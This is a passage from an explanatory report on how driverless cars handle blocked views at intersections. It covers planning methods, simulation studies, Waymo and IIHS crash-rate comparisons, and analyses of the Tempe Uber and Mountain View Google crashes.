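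RSS lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay below some reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. In the crossing condition, this amounts to choosing u. If the car planned for the worst case instead, it could never pull out, because however far it sees past the corner of a building, a vehicle just out of sight could in principle be going fast enough to hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the RSS rules. They leave the actual values to discussion with regulators.

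### Planning with probabilities

Other planners estimate how likely a hidden road user is and accept a small risk. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) simulates the car's approach many times from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians appearing at random, and records how often the car gets through safely. If the designer accepts, say, a 5% chance of collision, the planner responds when the estimated chance of safe passage falls below 95%. It changes the car's acceleration just enough to bring that chance back up, so the car doesn't have to brake for every pedestrian who might be hidden.

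*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict where danger lies beyond the visible area. The planner then penalises speed in the risky places. Because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few encounters with hidden vehicles, the researchers generated artificial ones, in which an imaginary vehicle comes out of a blind zone and steers towards a conflict with the car while roughly keeping to the road.

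Unlike a worst-case planner, a probability-based planner can be less cautious where hidden traffic is rare. However, it does not support the claim that no permitted behaviour leads to a crash, and its estimate is only as good as its figures for how often people emerge and how fast they move. Worst-case planning needs only a maximum speed, not these frequencies.

### Where the guarantees end

The simplest failure is a hidden driver going faster than the car assumes, as in the crossing example. Raising the assumed speed from 40 to 60 mph protects the car from that driver, but the car must then see 45 metres farther before entering any such crossing, which may be impossible where a building blocks the view.

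Red-light runners are harder to plan for, because the car has a green light and would normally keep going. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car travelling at 30 mph can no longer stop before the conflict zone once it is 22 metres away, and it then needs about 2.3 seconds to get through and clear. In that time, someone running the red at 40 mph covers about 40 metres. If a queue hides that driver until the car is too close to stop, the car can only brake or swerve to make a crash less severe. To rule out such a crash, it would have to slow sharply at every green light where something blocked its view of the cross street. Planners generally don't attempt this. Nyberg and colleagues promise to avoid collisions with hidden road users who obey the rules, assuming that the car correctly detects everything in plain view.

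A car can also be too cautious. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three large parked vehicles on a narrow street with 32.5 centimetres of clearance. The car took 16.8 seconds when it ignored the blind zones, 29.1 seconds under moderate assumptions about walking pace and braking, and 76 seconds under assumptions of slow reactions, black ice and a sprinting pedestrian. Under the moderate assumptions, it slowed to below walking speed beside each vehicle and could still have hit a running child. The simulation did not cover a junction, but a van stopped beside a crosswalk blocks the view in the same way.

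Graubohm and colleagues found RSS inconsistent about how cautious a car should be where pedestrians may be hidden. Mobileye describes a planner that allows for a pedestrian behind every parked car as "too defensive". Yet one of the RSS conditions for clearing a car of blame is that its average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the impact must be lower than the pedestrian's. To meet that condition, a car might have to pass parked vehicles at less than 10 km/h before anyone has appeared. Graubohm and colleagues concluded that developers should not decide alone which collisions a car may fail to prevent, and called for a public debate. That seems right, since calculations cannot settle how much drivers should be delayed to protect a child who probably isn't there.

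### Fatal crashes replayed with a Waymo

Waymo has tested its software in simulations of real crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. In 72 of the crashes, a simulated Waymo could replace at least one vehicle. In 52 of the resulting 91 simulations, the Waymo replaced the driver whose surprising move began the crash, and in the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond.

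A Waymo put in the place of a speeding driver would keep to the speed limit, so it would arrive later and might avoid the crash by luck. The engineers therefore timed its approach so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They also kept the other driver from reacting, even in cases where the real driver had braked. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

The Waymo avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had started each one. At intersections, it did this mostly by stopping at red lights and waiting for a proper gap, so the result shows the benefit of obeying the rules but is little evidence of how the car handles hidden traffic.

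The responding role is more informative. In that role, the Waymo avoided a collision in 17 of 21 intersection cases and reduced the severity of the other four. It avoided all eleven crashes in which someone ran a red light. In the four collisions, a driver or motorcyclist turned left across its path at the last moment. The Waymo struck at 13 to 35 mph, compared with 39 to 51 mph for the original vehicles. In the worst collision, which involved a motorcyclist, the estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37%. The Waymo avoided four of the seven crashes in which it was going straight and an oncoming vehicle turned left in front of it.

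These simulations barely tested a blocked view, so the red-light result is weaker support for a sensor-only car than it appears. The simulator included buildings, trees and other fixed objects, but the records rarely showed where the surrounding traffic had been. The simulations therefore usually left out queues in the next lane, which can hide a red-light runner. Scanlon and colleagues say they don't know whether other vehicles would have blocked the view in the four left-turn collisions.

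Waymo also wanted a better comparison than the drivers who had crashed, some of whom may have been drunk, tired or looking elsewhere. Its engineers modeled a driver who is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict (NIEON), and so is more consistently attentive than any real person. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how they fitted the model's response times to recordings of people avoiding collisions and used the model as the standard the company's software had to meet.

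Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested the Waymo and the model driver in 16 of the Chandler conflicts. The model driver copied the Waymo's behaviour up to the start of each conflict, so the test compared only how they responded after that. The Waymo prevented 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while the model driver prevented 10 and removed 84%.

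A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, although the Waymo also had the lower injury risk in every case. The numbers exactly match those of the 2021 study, in which the Waymo had to brake or steer hard to avoid 12 collisions and failed to avoid four at intersections. The 2026 paper therefore probably reports on the same simulations and not on newer software. It still shows that the earlier result didn't depend on comparing the Waymo with bad drivers.

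### Tests at blocked intersections in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests put the blocked view at the centre. Wang and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to send a car towards an intersection where a parked truck hid pedestrians crossing at 1 m/s. They ran 50 random trials for each controller and setting. In one setting the car started 120 metres away at 6 m/s:

| How the car dealt with the hidden area | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
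|---|---|---|
| Kept the estimated risk below 5% (Wang and colleagues' method) | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Braked whenever it detected any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stopped at the intersection, then went | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Planned for the furthest a hidden pedestrian could walk | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Drove by a neural network trained on expert driving | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Followed a set speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

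The probability-based method was as safe as constant braking and took eight seconds less. In another setting, where the car started further away and at a lower speed, constant braking prevented every collision but took 55 seconds. The probability-based method took 27 seconds and had a collision in one of the 50 runs.

The controller that planned for the furthest a pedestrian could walk crashed in a tenth of its runs, although it should have been among the safest. It crashed because its model of the car's motion was slightly wrong, and a guarantee about hidden pedestrians is unreliable if the car doesn't slow down as the model predicts.

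These percentages are useful for comparing the controllers, but even one collision in 50 crossings would be far too many for a real robotaxi service. Fifty trials are also too few to detect small risks. A controller with no collisions in 50 trials could still have a true collision rate of about 6%.

Jia and colleagues tested their risk map on 100 scenes from Waymo's public driving data in which a hidden road user interacted with the recording car. They measured time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would hit if both carried on as they were. The lowest value in each scene averaged 3.6 seconds for a planner that ignored hidden areas, 4.4 seconds for one that set speed limits from reachable sets, and 7.7 seconds for the risk map. The planners could change only the car's speed along a recorded path, so the test could not show how other drivers would have reacted. Slowing down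 also tends to increase time to collision by itself, and the published measures do not include travel time. The reachable-set planner did best on the measure that most heavily penalises speed in risky places.

Uncertainty can also make a car freeze when nothing is hidden. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes 100 simulated trials at a four-way intersection with one other vehicle, whose intended direction the car did not know. One planner, a probability-based design, found no acceptable plan in 14% of its planning cycles, rising to 17% in left turns. Of the trials it completed without a collision, the car crossed the intersection in only 58% and froze in the rest. The paper's own planner kept a collision-free path available throughout. So a car can stay safe without freezing, at least with two vehicles on an otherwise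 empty road.

### A model of hazards over thousands of hours

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of continuous driving, slightly more than a year, rather than in a single encounter. It uses a stochastic model, in which a car switches at random between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 m/s (34 mph), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers took the rates at which the car switches states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads.

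In the model, the car could fail by briefly overlooking a hazard or by detecting it and responding wrongly. When the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise drove perfectly, the chance of a serious accident over the period was about 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one was similar. When it detected every hazard but its decisions failed at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, the chances were 1.2% for a serious accident and just over 2% for a minor one. Reducing that rate tenfold brought the total chance of an accident well below 1%.

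Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends most on the quality of the car's decisions. Their inputs weaken the comparison behind this conclusion, because one is a probability per hazard, the other is a rate per hour, and they chose the values for both. They also found that overlooked hazards did more harm between intersections than at them at high speed, but more harm at intersections at low speed.

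The model's most important limitation for a car with a blocked view is that it contains no hidden road users and omits accidents that perfect automation could not avoid. With flawless detection and decisions, the car's accident rate is zero by construction. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a car that makes no mistakes would still hit someone it had no means of detecting.

### Who decides how simulated people behave

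The other simulations have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues' pedestrians walked at a steady 1 m/s and never ran, which makes the test easier. The other drivers in Waymo's reconstructions never braked, which makes it harder. Jia and colleagues trained their risk map with hidden vehicles that sought out conflict. Each of these choices is defensible, but a car's score depends partly on them.

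Even simulations based on real events depend on assumptions about other drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The simulated car may brake where the real one did not, and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded path, then drives straight through it. To find out whether there would have been a crash, the engineers must model how the driver behind would have reacted.

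Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this defeats attempts to prove safety by driving billions of virtual miles. A simulator might predict the crash rate of one version of the software perfectly. But if the next version does something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator doesn't model that confusion, its prediction will be wrong without warning. They think proving that a simulator is realistic enough is as hard as proving that the car is safe. This problem applies to creeping into a crosswalk, because the safety of doing so depends on how people respond to the nose of an empty car.

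Only simulation can test a car thousands of times against a speeding driver at a blind corner without endangering people. But estimating how many such drivers a fleet will meet requires data from real streets. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly rejects relying on either simulation or road driving alone to decide that a car is ready.

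## Crash records of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Over that distance, Waymo counts 15 intersection collisions between one of its cars and another vehicle that injured someone. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 404, so its cars had 96% fewer. Waymo also counts 12 intersection crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, 95% fewer than the 241 it estimates for human drivers.

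If the comparison is sound, these figures contradict, for at least one large fleet, Nazarov's claim that unconnected driverless cars had shown no advantage over human drivers. Much of the apparent advantage is at intersections. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 389 of that difference came from collisions between vehicles at intersections.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

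Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article on the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. "Rider-only" means that the car has no human driver, though often it has no rider either. The newer figures were calculated with the same method over more miles.

Waymo's crash data comes from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under a Standing General Order. Companies have had to report many trivial collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with a reported injury or an airbag deployment, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police records used for comparison don't list untouched vehicles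 either. This makes the two datasets consistent, but it also omits any crash that a Waymo helped cause without contact.

To calculate a crash rate for human drivers, the researchers use police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state records, limited to passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo's rate includes each of its own cars that crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe in the comparison.

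NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of intersection crashes would fall from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 would still be about 95% fewer. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag crashes.

The researchers then weight the human benchmark by where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a rate of 4, which human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because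 the human mileage figures are annual averages.

The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Including them would make human drivers look safer at intersections, because it would add to the distance humans drove without adding ordinary intersections.

### Rates and uncertainty

Dividing the counts by the mileage gives Waymo 0.055 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections per million miles, or one every 18 million miles. The human benchmark is 1.49 per million, or one every 670,000 miles. For airbag crashes, the rates per million miles are 0.044 for Waymo and 0.89 for the human benchmark.

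The count of 15 is small enough that it could have been 10 or 20 by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. At 95% confidence, the averages that could plausibly produce a count of 15 range from 8.4 to 24.7 crashes over the same distance, or 0.031 to 0.091 per million miles. Compared with 404, this is a reduction of 94% to 98%. The same calculation for the 12 airbag crashes gives a reduction of 91% to 97%.

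These ranges account only for chance in Waymo's count. The benchmark could also be wrong, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to calculate the uncertainty in the correction for unreported injuries. However, the benchmark would have to be about 16 times too high for the top of the range for injury crashes to reach its true value.

The reduction is also too large to come only from Waymo's cars obeying the rules. A collision between two vehicles usually begins with one driver's mistake, so drivers on average cause about half of the collisions they are in. If Waymo's cars had only avoided causing collisions, about 200 of the 404 would remain, caused by other people running lights or turning across their path. Since only 15 did, either the cars avoided most of the crashes that others would have caused or the benchmark is too high, and both may be partly true.

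### Other types of crash

The intersection category covers only some of the crashes that happen at intersections. Waymo counts rear-end crashes and collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, wherever they happen.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
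| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The table's cyclist row would include any crash with a cyclist hidden behind a van, the case that worries the Berkeley engineers most. The row lists nine crashes against a benchmark of 65, and the statistical range for the reduction is 74% to 94%. But the table doesn't show how many of the nine happened at intersections, or whether something blocked the car's view.

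Rear-end crashes fell much less than the others. One possible reason is that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead but can do little about the driver behind. Waymo's table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, but Jang (2026) separated these cases in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using the same federal reports for all US operators. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found about 12 in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

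If Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes divide in the same proportion, other drivers ran into its cars from behind in about 78 of them. If human drivers are the ones hit in half of the benchmark's 169 crashes, they would be hit about 85 times. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind about as often as human drivers are, but run into the vehicle ahead far less often.

Cautious driving at intersections could contribute, because a driverless car that brakes for a cyclist who might be behind a van, or hesitates on a green light, may surprise the driver behind. Jang's analysis offers limited evidence on this. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. The difference might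 reflect good braking by the driverless cars, or stopping in a bad place.

Jang didn't find this pattern in rear-end crashes, where 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. This counts against the idea that driverless cars are rear-ended because they stop too often, but it doesn't rule out sharp braking while moving as a cause.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know where each rear-end crash happened, what the light was showing, how hard the driverless car braked and whether it had a reason to. They would also need the same information for human drivers at the same intersections. Waymo's sensors record most of this for its own cars, but nobody has equivalent records for ordinary drivers. Caution still seems worthwhile, because even if it caused all 88 rear-end crashes, the fleet avoided 389 intersection crashes.

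### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged, the researchers had 736 crashes from all operators. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it.

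They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. This crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. For T-bone and angle crashes, the types closest to Waymo's intersection category, the rate was 61% lower (statistical range 41% to 74%).

The 61% and 96% reductions measure different things. Teoh and colleagues included crashes that damaged only property, and Waymo's advantage is smaller for minor crashes. They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo and didn't correct for crashes that human drivers failed to report. The 23 T-bone and angle crashes in their data came from an earlier period.

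The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate for each whole urbanized area, while Waymo weighted it towards the streets its cars use. The table shows how much difference this makes for injury crashes of all types, per million miles. It omits Waymo's correction for unreported injuries so that both human columns cover police-reported crashes.

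| City | Human drivers, whole urbanized area | Human drivers, weighted to Waymo's streets | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 | 0.67 |

The benchmarks are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high. Some difference is reasonable, because the urbanized area extends well beyond the dense streets where Waymo built up its service. But a gap this large means the San Francisco result depends heavily on the weighting. Without the weighting, Waymo's cars still had 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in each of the four cities. Those reductions are conservative, because Waymo's count includes injuries that no one reported to the police.

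Rear-end crashes offer a rough check on the weighting, because how often other drivers hit a car from behind depends partly on how much traffic it meets. If Waymo's benchmark were three times too high overall, its cars would be rear-ended in injury crashes nearly three times as often as human-driven cars on the same streets. That seems unlikely unless the way Waymo's cars brake causes many of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, though with only 13 cases the difference could be due to chance.

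Jang's comparison avoids the problem because it uses each crash type's share of all crashes instead of mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had less than half the share among driverless crashes that they had among human ones. This fits the fall in intersection crashes, which Jang notes was also the largest reduction in the study by Kusano and colleagues. However, the comparison is weaker evidence than a crash rate. A language model sorted the crashes using the companies' own descriptions, and its labels matched the federal crash-type codes in 74% of the cases Jang could check.

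### Objections to Waymo's figures

Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, reported complaints that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo chooses the method and writes the papers, but it must report its crashes to a regulator that can investigate omissions. It also publishes the case numbers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its figures through March, said the company had paid significant attention to making the comparison fair and called the intersection results "particularly positive". The IIHS study is more independent, although it too relies on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions.

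Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that people actually do. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful driver, which Waymo has tested mainly in simulation.

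Newer safety equipment explains little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers of vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. They reported 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo, slightly smaller reductions than in the comparison with all human drivers. These figures cover all types of crashes, not just those at intersections.

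Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But airbags deploy even in empty cars, and the reduction in intersection crashes with an airbag deployment is almost the same as the reduction in those with an injury, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in intersection crashes with an injury.

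Waymo's cars also drive only on streets the company has mapped. The area weighting accounts for this by comparing them with people driving in the same places, but the result may not apply to unmapped roads, snow or fast rural junctions. Even within the service area, the mileage data don't show how many intersections the cars crossed or how many left turns they made. A robotaxi that chose routes with fewer permissive left turns would have fewer crashes without being better at making those turns. Avoiding the turns would improve safety, but it would not answer the Berkeley engineers.

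Waymo has responded to critics by saying that remote assistance is part of the system's design and that an outside audit found the programme follows industry practice. The crash record therefore measures the whole service, including its staff. A car that stops for help and blocks the junction doesn't appear in that record unless someone hits it.

The record is least informative about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about six over 271.3 million miles. Only one or two of those would be at intersections if the national share of deaths there applied. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low. It includes them among crashes with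 serious injuries. Across all crash types, its cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

### Earlier figures that looked worse

Grembek and colleagues cited an early California count in which 58 of 66 automated-car crashes happened near intersections. This doesn't establish that intersections were a particular weakness, because the count lacked a measure of exposure, meaning how much of their driving the cars did near intersections. On a grid of city streets, a car is seldom far from an intersection, so most of its crashes will happen near one however well it drives. The count also included crashes that the automated car did nothing to cause. Favarò and colleagues analysed the California reports up to March 2017 and, according to Jang's summary, found that in most crashes someone ran into the automated car from behind, usually when it was stopped or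 barely moving.

Early crash rates per mile were not directly comparable with those of human drivers. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 Waymo crashes over 4.1 million test miles between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. But California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, so Waymo's count included scrapes that a human driver would not have reported. The Waymo cars also had safety drivers who could take over.

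Grembek and colleagues used those takeovers, called disengagements, as another measure. Waymo reported one about every 5,000 miles in 2016 and every 5,500 miles in 2017, while American drivers had a reported accident about every 500,000 miles. The engineers took Waymo's definition to mean that a crash could have followed without the takeover, but that covers a wide range of risks, and Waymo decided which takeovers to report. The figures gave reason to doubt that the 2017 cars were ready to drive alone, but they can't be converted into a crash rate, especially for the cars of 2026.

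The most direct contrary evidence is still a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang describes. It compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, matching them by conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 1.98 times those of human-driven vehicles in turns and 5.25 times at dawn or dusk.

The result for turns appears to conflict with Waymo's record, but the study combined driverless systems with supervised driver assistance. Comparing crashes also makes it hard to separate the risk of each turn from the number of turns. If automated vehicles turn more often than other cars, as robotaxis might when circling a block to collect passengers, they will have more crashes while turning even if each turn is just as safe. "Turning" also covers much more than left turns across oncoming traffic, which Jang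 found to be less common among driverless crashes. The study is a reason to examine turns separately, but it is weak evidence that today's driverless cars are worse at them.

### Other operators

Waymo's crash record doesn't represent the whole industry. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless cars until October 2023. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, based on about 750,000 miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. The rates cover all crashes, including minor ones.

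Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. T-bone and angle crashes made up 41% of these, compared with 36% for Waymo. These shares don't show how often either company's cars crashed at intersections. Cruise also drove mostly in San Francisco, while nearly half of Waymo's crashes were in Phoenix.

In the same data, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes that met the standard, including those under human supervision. Zoox's crash rate can't be calculated because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period the institute studied, and the Chinese company Baidu runs most of its robotaxis where American reporting rules don't apply. The 96% reduction at intersections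 therefore applies only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. That would allow the same comparison for other fleets, but judging how well they handle intersections would also require counting their crossings and turns.

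## Crashes involving hidden cars and red-light runners

Fleet records show how often driverless cars crash, but they seldom show when the other road user came into view or what could have prevented the collision. Reports on individual crashes sometimes include those details, but they can't provide a crash rate because they leave out safe crossings and crashes that cars avoided by waiting. Many also rely on the operator's own account, because companies file the federal crash reports themselves, as NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) explains. Since June 2025, the reporting threshold has been closer to the one for police reports, according to IIHS, so recent files should contain fewer minor crashes.

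### The Tempe crash

On 24 March 2017, an Uber test car was involved in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with two employees in the front seats. Grembek and colleagues developed their proposal for roadside messages from an analysis of this crash.

The car, a Volvo SUV, was heading south on McClintock Drive in the rightmost of three lanes, passing stopped traffic in the other two. Coming the other way, a Honda driver had entered the intersection on green, with five seconds left on the crosswalk timer, and stopped before turning left. The driver then turned slowly across the two blocked lanes, believing that "the third lane had no one coming in it", according to a police statement quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Safety Driver*. The Volvo entered on yellow at 38 mph, and the Honda hit its left side. The Volvo then struck a signal pole, tipped onto its side and hit two more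 vehicles. No one was seriously injured.

Police cited the Honda driver for failing to yield. The driver and one witness told police that the Volvo had seemed to speed up to beat the light, Government Technology reported. Other witnesses did not blame the Volvo, according to Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017). The Uber employee behind the wheel gave the figure of 38 mph. The police report does not cover what the software detected, and Uber would not say whether it had shared sensor data with investigators.

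Grembek and colleagues therefore had to infer what went wrong. They list four possible errors:

1. The Volvo's software may not have known that oncoming traffic was allowed to turn left.
2. It did not predict that the light would turn yellow before the car entered the intersection.
3. It did not allow for the stopped traffic, which hid any turning vehicle until the Volvo was within 10 feet of the stop line.
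4. The Honda driver could see only 10 feet into the Volvo's lane and did not realise that the queue might hide a fast car farther back.

At 38 mph, a car covers 10 feet in less than a fifth of a second. Grembek and colleagues calculate that the Volvo would have needed 49 feet to stop, but they assume no reaction time and braking at 32 feet per second squared, about the most tyres can manage on a dry road. With the half-second reaction and firm braking used in the earlier examples, it would have needed about 107 feet. The Honda's path crossed the lane beyond the stop line, so the Volvo had more than 10 feet to stop in, but probably far less than 107.

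### How messages could have helped

Grembek and colleagues say their proposed signal broadcast, called a SPaT (signal phase and timing) message, could easily have prevented the first two errors. But the car might have got much of the same information from its map and the crosswalk timer, without a radio.

In the engineers' account, the SPaT message warns the Volvo several seconds before the yellow. Because the queue blocks its view of the turning path, the Volvo then slows down enough to detect the Honda and stop. Slowing down prevents the crash, since the message would not have revealed the Honda, and the queue was a good reason to slow down regardless of the signal. If the Honda driver had turned ten seconds earlier, in the middle of the green, the Volvo's view would have been just as poor, but the message would have given it no reason to slow down.

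A blind-zone message deals with the hidden car more directly. Detectors would cover the Honda's route from its stop line to its exit from the intersection. As in the right-turn example, the intersection would send its message only if the route was empty. With the Honda there, the Volvo would receive no message, so it would slow to a stop.

However, a car waiting to turn left would occupy the blind zone just as a moving one would. On a busy road a car is often waiting to turn, so the Volvo would often have to slow down anyway, unless the detectors could distinguish waiting cars from moving ones.

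The engineers also propose warning the Honda's driver. A detector about 200 feet before the Volvo's stop line would register the Volvo, which at 38 mph would be 3.6 seconds from the line. They assume the Honda could stop within three seconds. However, the driver would get the warning only if the Honda had a receiver, which a 2008 model probably lacked. They also suggest a roadside warning sign for left-turning drivers, taken from an earlier federal research programme. The sign would have had a better chance of reaching this driver because it needs no equipment in either car.

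### Would slowing down have been enough?

The highest speed at which the Volvo could have been traveling and still stopped in time depends on how far beyond the stop line the two cars' paths crossed, which Grembek and colleagues do not give. If the paths crossed 30 feet beyond the line, the Volvo had 40 feet to stop after the Honda came into view. With the same reaction time and braking, it could have stopped in that distance if it was traveling at up to 21 mph. If the paths crossed only 10 feet beyond the line, it could have stopped in time only at 14 mph or less.

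A smaller reduction in speed might not have prevented the crash. From 30 mph, with 40 feet available, the Volvo would still have reached the Honda's path at 24 mph. But the lower speed would have given the Honda driver more time to brake.

A planner that allowed for a hidden left-turner could probably have prevented the Tempe crash without outside help. Slowing gently from 38 to 21 mph and speeding up again would have delayed the Volvo by a little over two seconds. But the car would have to slow beside every queue that hid a turning path, and drivers behind it might not expect that with a green light and an open lane ahead. A blind-zone message would remove the delay whenever the turning path was empty.

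### A van that ran a red light in Mountain View

On 23 September 2016, a van ran a red light in Mountain View, California, and hit a Lexus that Google was using to test its self-driving system. Google said the Lexus's light had been green for at least six seconds before the car entered the intersection (Morris, 2016), so Grembek and colleagues describe the van as entering six seconds after its own light turned red. They say Google could have programmed the car to avoid the crash if the car had received two seconds' warning.

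According to Google's monthly report, quoted in Quartz's *Google’s latest self-driving car crash landed its test driver in the hospital*, the Lexus's software detected the van approaching at 30 mph, predicted that it would run the light and began to brake. The test driver then took over. The van hit the right side of the Lexus at 30 mph, while the Lexus was going 22 mph. Quartz thought Google's wording implied that the driver may have interfered with the car's attempt to avoid the crash, but Google did not say so, nor did it say how long before the impact the software had detected the van.

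The two-second claim is plausible. A car doing 22 mph travels about 20 metres in two seconds, but it can stop in 13 metres with a half-second reaction and firm braking. On the same assumptions, any car travelling below about 40 mph can stop in time if the warning arrives two seconds before it would reach the other vehicle's path.

It is less clear that a roadside system could have given a reliable warning that early. The engineers' evidence is that a camera at another intersection detected a different red-light runner at least two seconds before the vehicle entered. Two seconds before entering, a van doing 30 mph is 27 metres away and could still stop in about 22 metres if its driver braked firmly, so the system would have to predict that the driver was not going to stop, and it would sometimes be wrong. The prediction might often be right, because most drivers start braking earlier than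 that for a light that has been red for several seconds. But each false warning could make a car brake hard on a green light with traffic behind it.

A slower approach might have helped the Lexus too, but something would have had to make it slow down before its software identified the van as a threat. Google didn't say whether anything blocked the view.

### Cruise's left turn in June 2022

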